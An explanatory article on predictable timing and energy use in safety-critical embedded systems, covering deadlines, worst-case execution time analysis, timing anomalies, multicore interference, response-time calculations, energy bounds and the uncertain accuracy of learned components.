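# Predictable run-time behaviour as a precondition for safety: timing, energy and the uncertain worth of learned components

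## What predictable run-time behaviour means and why safety depends on it

Flight control computers, pacemakers and the software that brakes a car are safety-critical systems, which means their failure can injure people or do serious damage. Engineers have to show that such a system is safe before anyone relies on it, so they need to know in advance how it will behave when it runs. That behaviour includes what the system computes, how long each computation takes and how much energy it uses. It is predictable if engineers can establish, before the system runs, that all of it will stay within stated bounds.

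Engineers need to bound two kinds of program property. Functional properties concern what a program computes, such as whether it reports a pedestrian who is really there. Extra-functional properties concern how the program computes it, and the main ones here are duration and energy use. The two kinds affect each other in a machine that moves through the world, but hardly at all in an office program, where a slow payroll run still pays the right wages.

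### When a correct answer comes too late

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers another 2 m for every 100 ms of delay before it brakes. Suppose the camera first gets a clear view of an obstacle at 40 m, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 m/s every second. Stopping then takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. That leaves 15 m for everything that has to happen before braking starts, a distance the car covers in 750 ms. If slow software delays braking until 900 ms, the car will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even if the software detected it correctly.

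The 750 ms is a deadline, the latest time at which a result is still useful or safe. The speed, brakes and distance determine it, and the programmer cannot change it. At 10 m/s the same car would have well over three seconds. At 30 m/s it would need 56 m to stop, so no software could be fast enough.

Stankovic and Ramamritham (1990), in *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?*, define real-time systems as those whose correctness depends on when results appear as well as on the results themselves. They classify these systems' deadlines by the value of a late result. A result has no value after a hard deadline, so there is no point in finishing the task, but it keeps a reduced value after a soft deadline, so the system should still finish.

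Whether a deadline is hard is a separate question from whether missing it does harm. Stankovic and Ramamritham reserve the word "critical" for tasks where a missed deadline may cause a catastrophe. A frame of video for a passenger's screen may be useless a moment late without endangering anyone. Many writers use "hard" to mean both that a late result is useless and that it is dangerous. Stankovic and Ramamritham object to this because designers who treat every hard deadline as critical end up with overbuilt and inflexible systems.

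### Stankovic and Ramamritham's account of predictability

By 1990, designers of real-time systems all wanted predictability but meant different things by it. Stankovic and Ramamritham proposed that a system is predictable when someone can demonstrate or prove that it meets its requirements, given the assumptions made about matters such as failures and workload. So it means little to call a system predictable without naming the requirements and assumptions.

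One of their examples is a computer that always starts to respond to an interrupt (a signal demanding immediate attention) within 30 microseconds. It is predictable with respect to that requirement, but it may still finish tasks late because new interrupts can delay work already under way. If at most two interrupts overlap, interrupts of the same type arrive at least 100 microseconds apart, and each triggers a 5-microsecond task with a deadline of 100 microseconds, every task finishes in time. Two waits and two tasks take at most 70 microseconds. The designers can guarantee this on the same hardware because they know more about the interrupts it will receive.

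In another example, a system has 100 tasks that recur at fixed intervals, 25 of them critical. The designers treat all 100 as critical and fix the order of execution in advance. They also leave out caches (small fast memories that hold recently used data) and virtual memory, because they need to know how long each instruction takes. This design fully guarantees the system's timing as long as nothing breaks and the designers' figures are right, but it makes the system hard to change.

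This works for an assembly line that never delivers more than five items a minute, but not for a team of robots on Mars, the example given of future systems. The requirements proposed for such systems are graded. Every critical task must always meet its deadline. Designers might also require that 97% of the other hard tasks and 95% of the soft ones finish in time, and the scheduler should be able to work out at any moment which current tasks will meet their deadlines.

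They described two ways to achieve predictability. In the layer-by-layer approach, engineers make the hardware predictable, then the operating system on top of it, then the application. In the top-layer approach, only the application's deadlines matter, so the lower layers can run as fast as possible. This approach needs a simple error handler that can bring the system to a safe state. If the deadline is *D* and the handler needs at most time *C*, the system reserves the processor so that the handler can start at some time *D′* no later than *D* − *C*. If the main activity hasn't finished by *D′*, the handler takes over.

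In the car example, the deadline is 750 ms and the emergency braking routine needs 50 ms, so an elaborate analysis of the scene can use the first 700 ms. Designers don't have to prove how long that analysis would take to finish, but they do have to prove that the routine fits into 50 ms and that braking is safe. Stankovic and Ramamritham therefore wanted layer-by-layer methods for a handler like this routine, and for any critical activity that must be completed and has no safe substitute. Predictability is then required of a smaller part of the system, where it is easier to achieve.

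### Speed, constancy and determinism

A faster computer is not always more predictable, and speed can even cause a missed deadline. *Real Time Systems*, a set of course notes from Florida State University, gives an example in which shortening one job makes another miss its deadline. In the example, whose numbers follow, the processor always picks the waiting job with the earliest deadline and never interrupts a job once it has started.

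| Job | Arrives | Needs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 ms | 40 ms | 100 ms |
| B | 30 ms | 60 ms | 200 ms |
| C | 35 ms | 20 ms | 80 ms |

Job A finishes at 40 ms, when jobs B and C are both waiting. C has the earlier deadline, so it goes first and finishes at 60 ms, and B then runs and meets its deadline too. If A takes only 30 ms, B is the only job waiting when A finishes, so the processor starts B and stays busy until 90 ms. C then finishes at 110 ms, 30 ms too late. An engineer who had tested only the slow case would have found no missed deadlines.

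The choice of processor raises a similar problem. The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a program is the longest it can take on given hardware. Engineers usually can't find the exact figure for a modern processor, so they calculate a safe upper bound. In *Worst-case performance for real-time systems*, Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues (2025) use these bounds to compare some imaginary processors. Processor A is the fastest on average, but so complicated that the best available bound is very high. Processor B is slower on average and has a longer true worst case, but its bound is lower. They would choose B over A for real-time work because the true worst case is unknown and the designer can only plan around the bound.

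Predictability is closer to constancy than to speed, and some researchers have more or less equated it with constancy. One measure that Schoeberl and colleagues review divides a program's shortest possible running time by its longest, so a program that always takes the same time scores a perfect 1. Another uses the gap between the true worst case and the calculated bound. Both require figures that engineers rarely have. The second can also favour a plain processor without caches, because its calculated bound is close to its true worst case, even though that worst case is very long. Kirner and Puschner, in *Time-Predictable Computing*, found no agreement on what predictability means. Rather than score predictability itself, Schoeberl and colleagues would compare the bounds that a processor, compiler and analysis tool together achieve on a standard set of programs.

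For safety, meeting deadlines seems to matter more than taking the same time on every run. A program that takes anywhere from 10 to 60 ms will meet a 100 ms deadline, while one that always takes exactly 120 ms will miss it. Stankovic and Ramamritham give the example of 25 independent recurring tasks, scheduled by a rule that always gives priority to the task that recurs most often. The order of execution keeps changing, but every task meets its deadline as long as together they need less than 69% of the processor's time (ignoring the little time spent switching between tasks).

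This tolerance of variation has a limit, as Lee (2015) points out in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Suppose one task switches a motor on and has a deadline of 21 ms, and another switches it off and has a deadline of 42 ms. Both tasks can meet their deadlines but still run in the wrong order. An upper limit on duration is therefore sometimes too weak a requirement, and designers also have to fix the order or rule out early results.

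People most often confuse predictability with determinism. A system is deterministic if the same input and starting state always give the same result, and predictable if someone can work out that result beforehand. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) treats the two properties as distinct and does not infer predictability from determinism. A chaotic physical system may be fully deterministic, yet a tiny error in measuring its starting state still ruins the forecast.

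Garland, James and Bradley (2013), in *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, recorded the load that various programs put on Intel-based machines and built deterministic models to forecast it. The load was easy to forecast for simple programs but not for more complex ones such as gcc, a widely used compiler. The researchers conjecture that complexity can in practice overwhelm such models even though the underlying machine is deterministic.

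Determinism can also hold for one property but not another. Lee notes that a C program can fully determine its result, but the language has no way to express when that result should arrive. Two processors can both execute the program correctly but take different amounts of time.

A neural network can be deterministic but still hard to predict. It is a long calculation with many numerical parameters, which are set by training on data. Once the parameters are fixed, the network can produce the same output every time it is given the same input, provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way. Its designers can then replay any mistake exactly, which helps them find out what went wrong. However, they generally cannot predict what the network will report for a new photograph without running it.

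### Why the bounds have to come before deployment

Testing shows only how a system behaved in the runs that were tested. The safety argument for a car must also cover runs in traffic and weather that nobody tried, with the processor's caches in states that nobody recorded. A bound can cover these runs because it holds for every run that satisfies its assumptions, but it gives no guarantee when those assumptions fail. Lee credits the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz with the principle that any definitive claim about a system is really a claim about a model of it. Engineers therefore have to argue separately that the machine matches the model.

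The flight control program in a commercial aircraft does not determine its own timing, so the authorities certify it together with the processor it runs on. Switching to a newer chip would mean repeating much of the certification work. According to Lee, manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus therefore stockpile enough microprocessors for a whole production run, which may last 50 years.

Certification rules cover timing. The main software standard in aviation is DO-178C. *Relation to safety standards*, from the timing-analysis tool vendor AbsInt, lists worst-case execution timing among the points that engineers must verify in the code, under accuracy and consistency. Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, says that under the older DO-178B each task usually gets a time budget, and the outputs are on time if every task stays within its budget.

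Multicore processors make those budgets harder to justify. Programs running at once on separate cores compete for the same memory and connections, so one program can slow down another that is unrelated to it. The European and American aviation regulators warn in nearly identical wording, in EASA's *AMC 20-193* (2022) and the FAA's *AC 20-193* (2024), that this interference may make safety-critical software behave unsafely or leave it too little time to finish. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* separates the checks this requires into two levels, the execution time of the code itself and the response time once the scheduler has shared out the processor.

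The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from the moment a fault occurs to the moment it could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acted. The system has to both detect the fault and react to it within that interval. The physical situation sets this limit, as it does the 750 ms in the braking example.

### Unpredictable worth

In *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems*, Agrawal, Baruah and Burns (2020) argue that systems that use machine learning tend to be unpredictable in function as well as in timing and energy consumption. Their function is unpredictable because it is often hard to know beforehand how good the result of a computation will be. Agrawal, Baruah and Burns write that designers of safety-critical systems have sophisticated techniques for coping with unpredictable timing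 and energy consumption, but they thought the safety-critical systems community had studied unpredictable function much less.

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, that gets its behaviour from training on data. The literature calls it a "learning-enabled component", a term that Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*, trace to a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The worth of a result is a number that measures how good it is for the task. Agrawal, Baruah and Burns mostly call it "value" and suggest thinking of it as progress towards the overall objective. For an obstacle detector, it might be the share of obstacles in view that the detector finds. Functional uncertainty means not knowing in advance whether, or how far, the output will be correct.

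Engineers need an upper limit on time and a lower limit on worth that hold for every run. Tools for limiting time have existed for decades. Agrawal, Baruah and Burns ask the research community to develop comparable tools for worth. They concede that this is "a major 'ask'", but see no other path to using learned components safely and effectively.

That last claim is a judgement they do not prove, and it is probably a little too strong if it means that every learned component needs a useful guarantee of its own. Their scheduling model requires only that some choice of components, conventional ones included, can guarantee enough worth in total. Stankovic and Ramamritham's error handler takes a similar approach. Either way, engineers must be able to establish a guarantee for some part of the system before it runs.

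A single component can also have a predictable running time but uncertain accuracy. Many networks consist of a known number of layers of matrix arithmetic, and Agrawal, Baruah and Burns regard their running times as very predictable. An engineer may therefore know almost to the millisecond when an answer will arrive but have little idea whether it will be right. During operation, a late answer is also much easier to detect than a wrong one. A timer can detect that 700 ms have passed, but the car has no true list of obstacles to check the network's answer against.

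## Bounding execution time before a program runs

No general method can find an upper bound on the execution time of every program, because it would also have to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible. According to *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a 2008 survey by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, real-time programmers avoid this problem by writing only programs that are guaranteed to terminate. Every loop has a maximum number of iterations, and any recursion has a fixed maximum depth.

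A program's running time varies with its input and the processor's starting state. If engineers knew which input and starting state produced the longest run, they could run the program once and time it. They usually know neither, so they either calculate a bound from the code or estimate one from measurements.

### Calculating the longest path

Static analysis calculates a bound without running the program. The analysis tool usually works on the machine code, because the compiler may have rearranged what the programmer wrote. It divides the code into basic blocks, stretches of instructions with one entry point and no branching inside. It then builds a control-flow graph that shows which blocks can follow each block.

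Take a small program that averages ten temperature readings and replaces any reading that is out of range.

| Block | What it does | Longest time (cycles) | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sets up | 5 | B |
| B | Checks whether any readings are left | 2 | C or F |
| C | Fetches a reading and checks its range | 6 | D or E |
| D | Replaces a bad reading | 20 | B |
| E | Accepts a good reading | 4 | B |
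| F | Outputs the average | 8 | none |

The tool needs a limit on how many times the loop can repeat, which here is ten. It can often calculate this limit from the loop counter's starting value, step and final value. Otherwise the programmer has to supply the limit, and a mistake can make the execution-time bound wrong.

The times in the table have to come from a model of the processor. On old, simple processors, each instruction took a fixed time listed in the manual. On a modern processor, the time of one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what ran before it. If the instruction or its data is not in the cache, the processor may have to wait for main memory. The pipeline, which works on several instructions at once, may also stall while one instruction waits for another's result.

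The tool therefore computes the possible cache and pipeline states at each point in the program. It counts an instruction as a sure cache hit only if the instruction is in the cache on every path to that point. To do the same for data, it also needs the memory addresses being accessed, so it calculates the range of values each register (a storage slot inside the processor) can hold.

The last step is to find the longest path. Let *a* to *f* be the number of times that blocks A to F run. The tool looks for the largest possible value of

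5*a* + 2*b* + 6*c* + 20*d* + 4*e* + 8*f*

under these constraints:

- *a* = 1 and *f* = 1, because the program starts once and ends once
- *b* = *a* + *d* + *e*, because B runs only after A, D or E
- *b* = *c* + *f*, because B leads to C or F
- *c* = *d* + *e*, because C leads to D or E
- *c* ≤ 10, because there are ten readings

This is an integer linear program, which means the unknowns are whole numbers and the sum and constraints are linear. The sum is largest when all ten readings are bad. Block B then runs 11 times, C and D run ten times each, and E never runs, so the bound is 5 + 22 + 60 + 200 + 8 = 295 cycles.

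Even this small program has 1,024 possible paths, because each of the ten readings can be good or bad. The calculation never lists them, so researchers call it the implicit path enumeration technique. *WORTEX* (Reymond, Amalou and Puaut, 2024) describes it as the usual basis of current static methods for both time and energy.

Knowing more about the program can tighten the bound. If seven of the ten readings come from sensors that never deliver a bad one, the engineer can add the constraint *d* ≤ 3, and the bound falls to 183 cycles.

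Knowledge about the cache can matter just as much. Suppose block C takes 6 cycles when its instructions are in the cache and 26 when they are not. If the tool cannot determine whether they are cached, it has to assume 26 cycles on every pass through the loop, and the bound rises from 295 to 495. If it can prove that the instructions stay in the cache after the first pass, it can treat that pass separately and get a bound of 315. Wilhelm and colleagues recommend separating cases in this way because otherwise one slow pass can force the tool to assume that every pass is slow.

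Integer linear programs can take very long to solve. Wilhelm and colleagues nevertheless rule out the near-optimal solutions that engineers would accept in many other fields, because a near-maximum here is a time that the program might exceed.

They also point out that chip makers usually disclose too little for anyone to check a processor model fully. Engineers can test the model by comparing its predictions with measurements, which can reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none.

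### Why the longest observed run is not a bound

Most of industry measured execution times instead when Wilhelm and colleagues wrote their survey. *Reconciling Time Predictability and Performance in Future Computing Systems* (Cazorla, Abella and colleagues, 2017) still calls measurement the most common technique in industry. Engineers run the program many times with inputs they expect to be slow and record the longest time.

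Suppose the engineers test the averaging program on thousands of real batches, none of which contains more than two bad readings. The longest run takes 167 cycles. Adding a 20% safety margin gives about 200, far below the 295 cycles the program takes if all ten readings are bad. The tests may also have missed the worst starting state of the cache, even on the paths they covered.

A hybrid method measures the blocks separately and then combines their times with the path calculation. It would find the path with ten bad readings even if no test followed that path. The resulting time bound is still unsafe if any block can take longer than it did in the tests. To reduce the work of measuring, Reymond and colleagues trained models on 30,000 measured blocks to predict the times of other blocks. They report that the predictions never fell below the real times on a simple low-power processor. This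 experimental result is encouraging, but it does not prove that future predictions will be high enough.

Measurement can be enough if the program has only one path. Schoeberl and colleagues describe "single-path" code, in which the compiler removes branches that depend on the data and makes every loop run its maximum number of times. In the averaging program, the processor would go through the instructions of both D and E for every reading and keep only the result it needs. If the blocks take the times in the table, every run takes 335 cycles. On suitably predictable hardware, a single measurement gives the worst case, but in this example that worst case is 40 cycles longer than the static bound for the ordinary program. Schoeberl and colleagues say that single-path code has so far performed worse than ordinary code with static analysis.

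### Estimating how rare a long run is

Safety standards such as ISO 26262 accept a very low probability of failure, so some researchers estimate the probability of a long run instead of trying to rule it out. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate rare floods. The result is a time and an exceedance probability, the chance that a run will take longer.

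In one version of the method, engineers divide their measurements into batches, of 100 runs each for example, and keep only the longest time from each batch. If the measurements meet certain conditions, these maxima approximately follow a known family of curves. Engineers fit three parameters to them: the location *μ*, the scale *σ* and the shape *ξ*. For a high value *x*, the chance that the longest run in a batch exceeds *x* is then roughly

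(1 + *ξ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

and when *ξ* is zero this becomes e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*).

Suppose *μ* is 200 microseconds and *σ* is 5 microseconds, and the engineers want a time that only one run in a billion will exceed, which corresponds to about one batch in ten million when each batch has 100 runs. That time is 281 microseconds if *ξ* is 0 and 401 microseconds if *ξ* is 0.1. Ten thousand runs give only 100 batch maxima, which are often too few to tell these two values of *ξ* apart. Because the engineers are extrapolating far beyond their measurements, a small error in the fitted *ξ* can change the result greatly.

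A task that runs 100 times a second runs 360,000 times an hour. If each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding its execution-time limit, engineers should expect about one exceedance in 2,800 hours of operation. That rate may be acceptable for one car but not for a fleet of a million. An exceedance doesn't always cause a missed deadline, since there may be time to spare.

The usual form of the theory requires the measured times to behave like independent draws from one distribution. A cache can violate this requirement, because each run may leave data that speeds up the next. In *Beyond the Traditional Analyses and Resource Management in Real-Time Systems*, Reghenzani (2021) studied the uncertainty of these estimates and whether the methods suit real platforms. He concluded that probabilistic timing analysis was still far from acceptable for certifying safety-critical systems.

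Researchers also disagree about whether test conditions can represent operation. Even a perfect statistical fit only describes runs under conditions like those in the tests. Cazorla and colleagues give the example of memory layout. The addresses of a program's code and data determine which parts of the cache they occupy, and so which of them push each other out. Suppliers often test their software before it is combined with the rest of the system, so they don't know its final addresses. The program may run slower in its final layout than in any layout they tested.

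They propose changing the hardware. Components whose timing varies only a little, such as the floating-point unit, would always run at their slowest speed during testing. Components whose timing varies a lot, such as caches, would behave randomly both in testing and in operation. Each test run would then sample a new cache layout from the same distribution as in operation, so engineers could calculate how likely they are to have missed a bad one.

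This seems a good solution for caches, but it doesn't cover the program's input. Random cache placement would not have produced a batch with ten bad readings. Cazorla and colleagues say they address the hardware's contribution to timing, so engineers still have to find the slow paths another way.

They also argue that static analysis is impractical for the most complex processors, because these have too many states and the resulting bounds are too high to be useful. One of them works for Rapita Systems, which sells measurement-based tools, but they accept static analysis as the reference method for simpler systems. The kind of evidence engineers can have therefore depends partly on the processor they choose.

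### When a delay makes the program faster

On some processors, a cache miss can lead to a shorter run than a hit, as Lundqvist and Stenström (1999) showed in *Timing anomalies in dynamically scheduled microprocessors*. Assuming a miss whenever the tool cannot prove a hit is therefore unsafe for these processors. When instructions compete for parts of a processor, one finishing early can make another late, just as finishing A early made C late in the earlier example of jobs A, B and C.

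The Motorola ColdFire 5307 shows another way this can happen. When it reaches a branch, it predicts which way the program will go and fetches instructions in advance. If the prediction is wrong, it has to undo the work, and the useless instructions have already displaced useful ones from the cache. A cache miss at the start of this process can delay the fetching until the right direction is known. If the miss takes 10 cycles and a wrong prediction would have added 25, a tool that assumes the miss will underestimate the worst-case running time by 15 cycles.

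*A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies*, by Reineke, Wachter and colleagues, defines an anomaly by comparing paths through a model of the hardware. A path is locally worst if every small step on it, such as fetching an instruction, takes as long as it can. The model has an anomaly if, for some sequence of instructions, another path takes longer in total than every locally worst path. The real processor is deterministic, but the model allows several paths because it leaves out part of the processor's state.

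On such a processor, the tool must follow both possibilities whenever it is unsure. Twenty uncertain memory accesses can produce more than a million combinations unless the tool can merge some. *Timing Anomalies Reloaded* (2010) demonstrates a timing anomaly even in the LEON2, a processor with a rather simple structure.

A delay can also grow as it passes through the processor, so that a 10-cycle wait adds 15 cycles to the run. Reineke and colleagues left such cases out because they saw no problem in them for timing analysis. Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines*, because engineers often analyse the parts of a system separately and then add up the delays, which gives too low a total if a delay can grow. Reineke and colleagues' position holds if the tool follows each delay through the whole program, but engineers who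 add delays afterwards have to account for the growth.

Rouizi and colleagues examined SIC, a processor core designed to be predictable. It does not use branch prediction, and it handles memory requests in program order. They proved that a local delay can never shorten a run on SIC, but found that some delays can lengthen it by more than the delay itself. Analyses that simply add up delays may therefore be unsafe even on a design that rules out one kind of anomaly.

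### Interference between processor cores

A common way to deal with the interference between cores that aviation regulators warn about is to add up the delays. Suppose four cores take turns to use a memory bus (the connection to main memory), and each access takes up to 10 cycles. Before each access, a program may have to wait for one access from each of the other three cores, which takes up to 30 cycles. A program that makes 1,000 accesses would need another 30,000 cycles in the worst case, even though the other cores may hardly use the bus. This figure may still be too low if delays can grow as they do on SIC.

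Engineers can reduce the upper bound on a program's execution time by limiting how many accesses the other cores make while it runs. If those cores can make only 500 accesses in total, they can add at most 5,000 cycles. The system must then enforce that limit in operation. Cazorla and colleagues prefer such bounds to a single absolute worst case, which they consider too pessimistic for complex chips.

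Dividing a shared resource helps only if the division is complete. Cazorla and colleagues describe ARM processors that let designers split the second-level cache between cores, but the cores still shared the queues for pending cache misses, so one core could fill them and delay all the others.

Engineers can estimate interference by timing a program while small test programs deliberately load the bus or cache. They also need to know how much of a delay came from other cores, but existing hardware counters often report how many requests a core sent to the bus and not how long it waited. Cazorla and colleagues propose counters that record how long each core waits for each other core, and they expect chip makers to find these easy to add.

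### From execution times to deadlines

A bound on execution time covers one task running without interruption. On a real processor, more urgent tasks may interrupt it, so engineers also need its response time, which runs from the moment the task becomes ready until it finishes. For tasks that recur regularly on a single core and have fixed priorities, they calculate the worst response time *R* from

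*R* = *C* + Σ ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉ · *C*ⱼ

*C* is the task's own WCET. The sum covers every task *j* with higher priority, where *T*ⱼ is the time between its starts and *C*ⱼ is its WCET. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉ is the largest number of times task *j* can start before the task in question finishes. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and that switching between them takes no time.

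*R* appears on both sides of the equation because a longer response leaves time for more interruptions. Engineers therefore start with *R* = *C*, substitute that value into the right-hand side, and repeat with each new result until the value stops changing.

Suppose three tasks have the following times. Tasks that recur more often have higher priority, and each task must finish before it is due to start again.

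| Task | WCET | Period and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ms | 4 ms |
| 2 | 2 ms | 6 ms |
| 3 | 3 ms | 13 ms |

Together the tasks need about 81% of the processor's time. The rule that guarantees such tasks will meet their deadlines applies only below 69%, so it cannot show whether these tasks will.

For task 3, the calculation starts with the task's own execution time, 3 ms. In that time tasks 1 and 2 each start once, which gives 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 ms. In 6 ms task 1 starts twice and task 2 once, which gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 ms. Repeating this step gives 9 ms and then 10 ms. In 10 ms task 1 starts three times and task 2 twice, and 3 + 3 + 4 is again 10 ms. Task 3 therefore always finishes within 10 ms, 3 ms before its deadline.

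If task 3 needs 5 ms instead, the calculation gives 9 and then stops at 12, and the task still meets its deadline. If it needs 6 ms, the calculation gives 10, 13 and then 16. At 12 ms task 3 still has 1 ms of work left, but tasks 1 and 2 start again and occupy the processor until 15 ms. Task 3 finishes at 16 ms, 3 ms after its deadline.

Suppose engineers used 5 ms as the WCET of task 3 because it never took longer in testing. The calculation would show that every deadline would be met. If a rare input made the task run for 6 ms, the extra 1 ms would delay the result by 4 ms and cause a missed deadline, even though the only error in the calculation was the WCET figure.

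A task can also miss its deadline because another task's WCET is wrong. If task 3 needs only 3 ms but task 1 can take 2 ms instead of 1, task 3 still misses its deadline. Interruptions can also make a WCET too low, because the interrupting task may push the interrupted task's data out of the cache. Engineers have to include the time to reload it.

*In Search of Butterflies* (Zini, Marković and colleagues, 2024) notes that real systems often have only "nominal execution times", which come from observation and are not safe bounds. It analyses what happens to a system when its tasks exceed these times.

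### Typical-case bounds

The worst case may be so rare that it gives a poor picture of normal operation. Quinton, Hanke and Ernst (2012), in *Formal Analysis of Sporadic Overload in Real-Time Systems*, introduced a way to describe both by running the response-time analysis twice, once with every possible start and once without the rare extra starts. The second analysis gives a typical-case bound, a tighter limit that holds in all but rare runs. They then calculate how often the response time can exceed this bound.

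Their introductory example has two tasks with the same period. If the period is 12 ms, the higher-priority task needs 4 ms and the other needs 6 ms, so the lower-priority task normally responds within 4 + 6 = 10 ms. The higher-priority task occasionally starts one extra time, at most once in three periods. This delays the lower-priority task beyond 12 ms, so the next regular start interrupts it as well, and the lower-priority task can take 18 ms to respond.

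Quinton and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the number of slow responses in a given stretch of time. They multiply the largest number of extra starts that can occur in that time by the largest number of responses that one extra start can delay. Unlike most probabilistic methods, this doesn't require the tasks' running times to be independent.

They applied the method to a recording of 12 tasks from a vehicle's running gear. One low-priority task ran every 10 ms and had a worst-case response bound of 8.616 ms. Leaving out about 0.4% of another task's starts reduced the bound to 4.288 ms, close to the longest observed response of 4.142 ms. At most seven in any 163 consecutive runs could exceed 4.288 ms, and those would still finish within 8.616 ms, before the next run was due.

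The calculation by Quinton and colleagues also limits how many slow responses can occur in shorter stretches, in this example to at most three in any 14 runs. This is useful for a control system that can tolerate a few late results but not many in a row, because an average rate of 4% would not by itself exclude seven slow responses one after another. In *Formal Analysis of Sporadic Bursts in Real-Time Systems*, Quinton, Negrean and Ernst later extended the approach to tasks that sometimes start many times in quick succession.

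The count is guaranteed only if extra starts are no more frequent than the engineers assume. In the running-gear experiment, Quinton and colleagues took that assumption from the recording. It therefore has the same weakness as the longest observed run, because extra starts might occur more often in a vehicle in use than they did in the recording. Engineers would need a separate reason to trust the assumed limit, such as a physical limit on how often a sensor can send signals.

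## Bounding energy use

A drone must keep enough battery energy to land, and an implanted defibrillator must keep enough to deliver a shock. For such devices, running out of energy can be as dangerous as missing a deadline. In *Worst-Case Energy Consumption*, Trilla, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) argue that developers of critical battery-powered devices need evidence that every critical task can finish within its energy budget.

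An upper bound on energy use also helps an operating system decide what to run. Suppose a sensor has 50 J left and its critical task needs at most 40 J. The operating system can safely run another task first only if that task needs at most 10 J.

The software's share of a device's total energy use varies between devices. A drone's motors usually use far more energy than its computer. Morse, Kerrison and Eder (2016), in *On the limitations of analysing worst-case dynamic energy of processing*, focus more on devices such as battery-powered sensors that rarely transmit, where the processor uses most of the energy.

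### Energy, average power and peak power

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Suppose a processor draws 20 mW for 9 ms and then 200 mW for 1 ms. It uses 380 microjoules (µJ) over the 10 ms, so its average power is 38 mW, and its peak is 200 mW.

A battery limits the total energy, while a solar panel limits the power available at any moment. A panel that delivers 100 mW could not run this processor without stored energy to cover the peak, even though the processor's average power is well below 100 mW. Average power over a longer period largely determines how hot the processor gets.

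### Finding the costliest path

The worst-case energy consumption (WCEC) of a program is the most energy that one run can use on given hardware. Jayaseelan, Mitra and Li published the first static analysis of WCEC in 2006, in *Estimating the Worst-Case Energy Consumption of Embedded Software*. They kept the path calculation used for execution time, but gave each block of code an upper limit on energy instead of time.

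The energy used by a block of code has two parts. Each instruction uses energy for its own work, such as a multiplication or a memory access. The processor also uses energy by staying on, and this part grows roughly with the block's execution time.

The program that averages ten temperature readings shows why the longest path may not use the most energy. Suppose block E, which accepts a good reading, also writes it to a memory that needs a lot of energy.

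| Block | What it does | Longest time (cycles) | Most energy (nJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sets up | 5 | 6 |
| B | Checks whether any readings are left | 2 | 2 |
| C | Fetches a reading and checks its range | 6 | 8 |
| D | Replaces a bad reading | 20 | 24 |
| E | Accepts and stores a good reading | 4 | 30 |
| F | Outputs the average | 8 | 10 |

With ten bad readings, the program takes 295 cycles and uses 6 + 22 + 80 + 240 + 10 = 358 nJ. With ten good readings it takes only 135 cycles but uses 6 + 22 + 80 + 300 + 10 = 418 nJ. An engineer who measured only the longest run would set the energy budget 60 nJ too low.

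Jayaseelan and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated a program that sorts five numbers. For many inputs, the program took longer but used less energy. They also multiplied the WCET by the average power for 11 programs, and for two of them the result was lower than the energy already observed. One of the two, which adds up a matrix, used 1,154 µJ, but the multiplication gave only 972 µJ.

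Their own estimates were 5% to 33% above the highest energy they observed. However, the observed figures came from a simulator that used largely the same power models as the analysis, so the comparison is a better test of the path calculation than of whether the models match a real chip.

### Energy that depends on the data

A processor uses energy when its wires and transistors switch between 0 and 1. Changing a value from 0000 to 1111 switches four bits, while changing it from 0111 to 1111 switches one. An instruction can therefore use different amounts of energy for different data, even if it always takes the same time.

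Engineers call the power used for switching dynamic power and approximate it as

*P* = *αCV*²*f*

where *α* is the share of the circuit that switches, *C* is its electrical capacitance, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. Static power is the power that leaks through the chip whenever it is on.

Morse and colleagues measured how data affects the power drawn by the Xcore XS1-L, a simple processor without caches. They ran an addition instruction with every pair of numbers from 0 to 255. One core drew 164 mW when idle, and the additions raised this by 34 to 96 mW. Including idle power, the most demanding addition drew about 31% more than the least demanding, although both took the same time.

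They then proved that finding the input that causes the most switching is NP-hard. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof turns a puzzle already known to be hard into a program. The puzzle is to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a list, where a condition might be "*x* is true or *y* is false". In the program, each satisfied condition switches extra bits, so the input that causes the most switching also solves the puzzle.

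Morse and colleagues conclude that no practical method can guarantee a bound that is both safe and tight for the energy that depends on the data being processed. Engineers can still get a safe bound by assuming that every instruction handles its worst possible data. This bound will usually be too high, because data that makes one instruction use a lot of energy may make the next one use little.

The difference may be modest for a whole program. In *Data Dependent Energy Modeling for Worst Case Energy Consumption Analysis*, Pallister, Kerrison and colleagues (2015) found that the data used in a multiplication instruction changed the power of the AVR, a simple 8-bit processor, by 15%. For an image-processing program and a matrix multiplication, whose run times are fixed, power varied by 9.1% and 6.5% on the AVR, and by 6.0% and 2.2% on the Xcore.

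Pallister and colleagues propose a statistical limit instead of a guaranteed one. They ran each program on random data, fitted a curve to the results and calculated a level they expect only one of all possible inputs to exceed. For the matrix multiplication on the AVR, this was 21.20 mW. They then looked for inputs that drew more power, both with a search algorithm and by hand. The highest result was 21.04 mW, which supports the limit but is only 0.16 mW below it. Like the statistical estimates of execution time, the limit depends on extrapolation.

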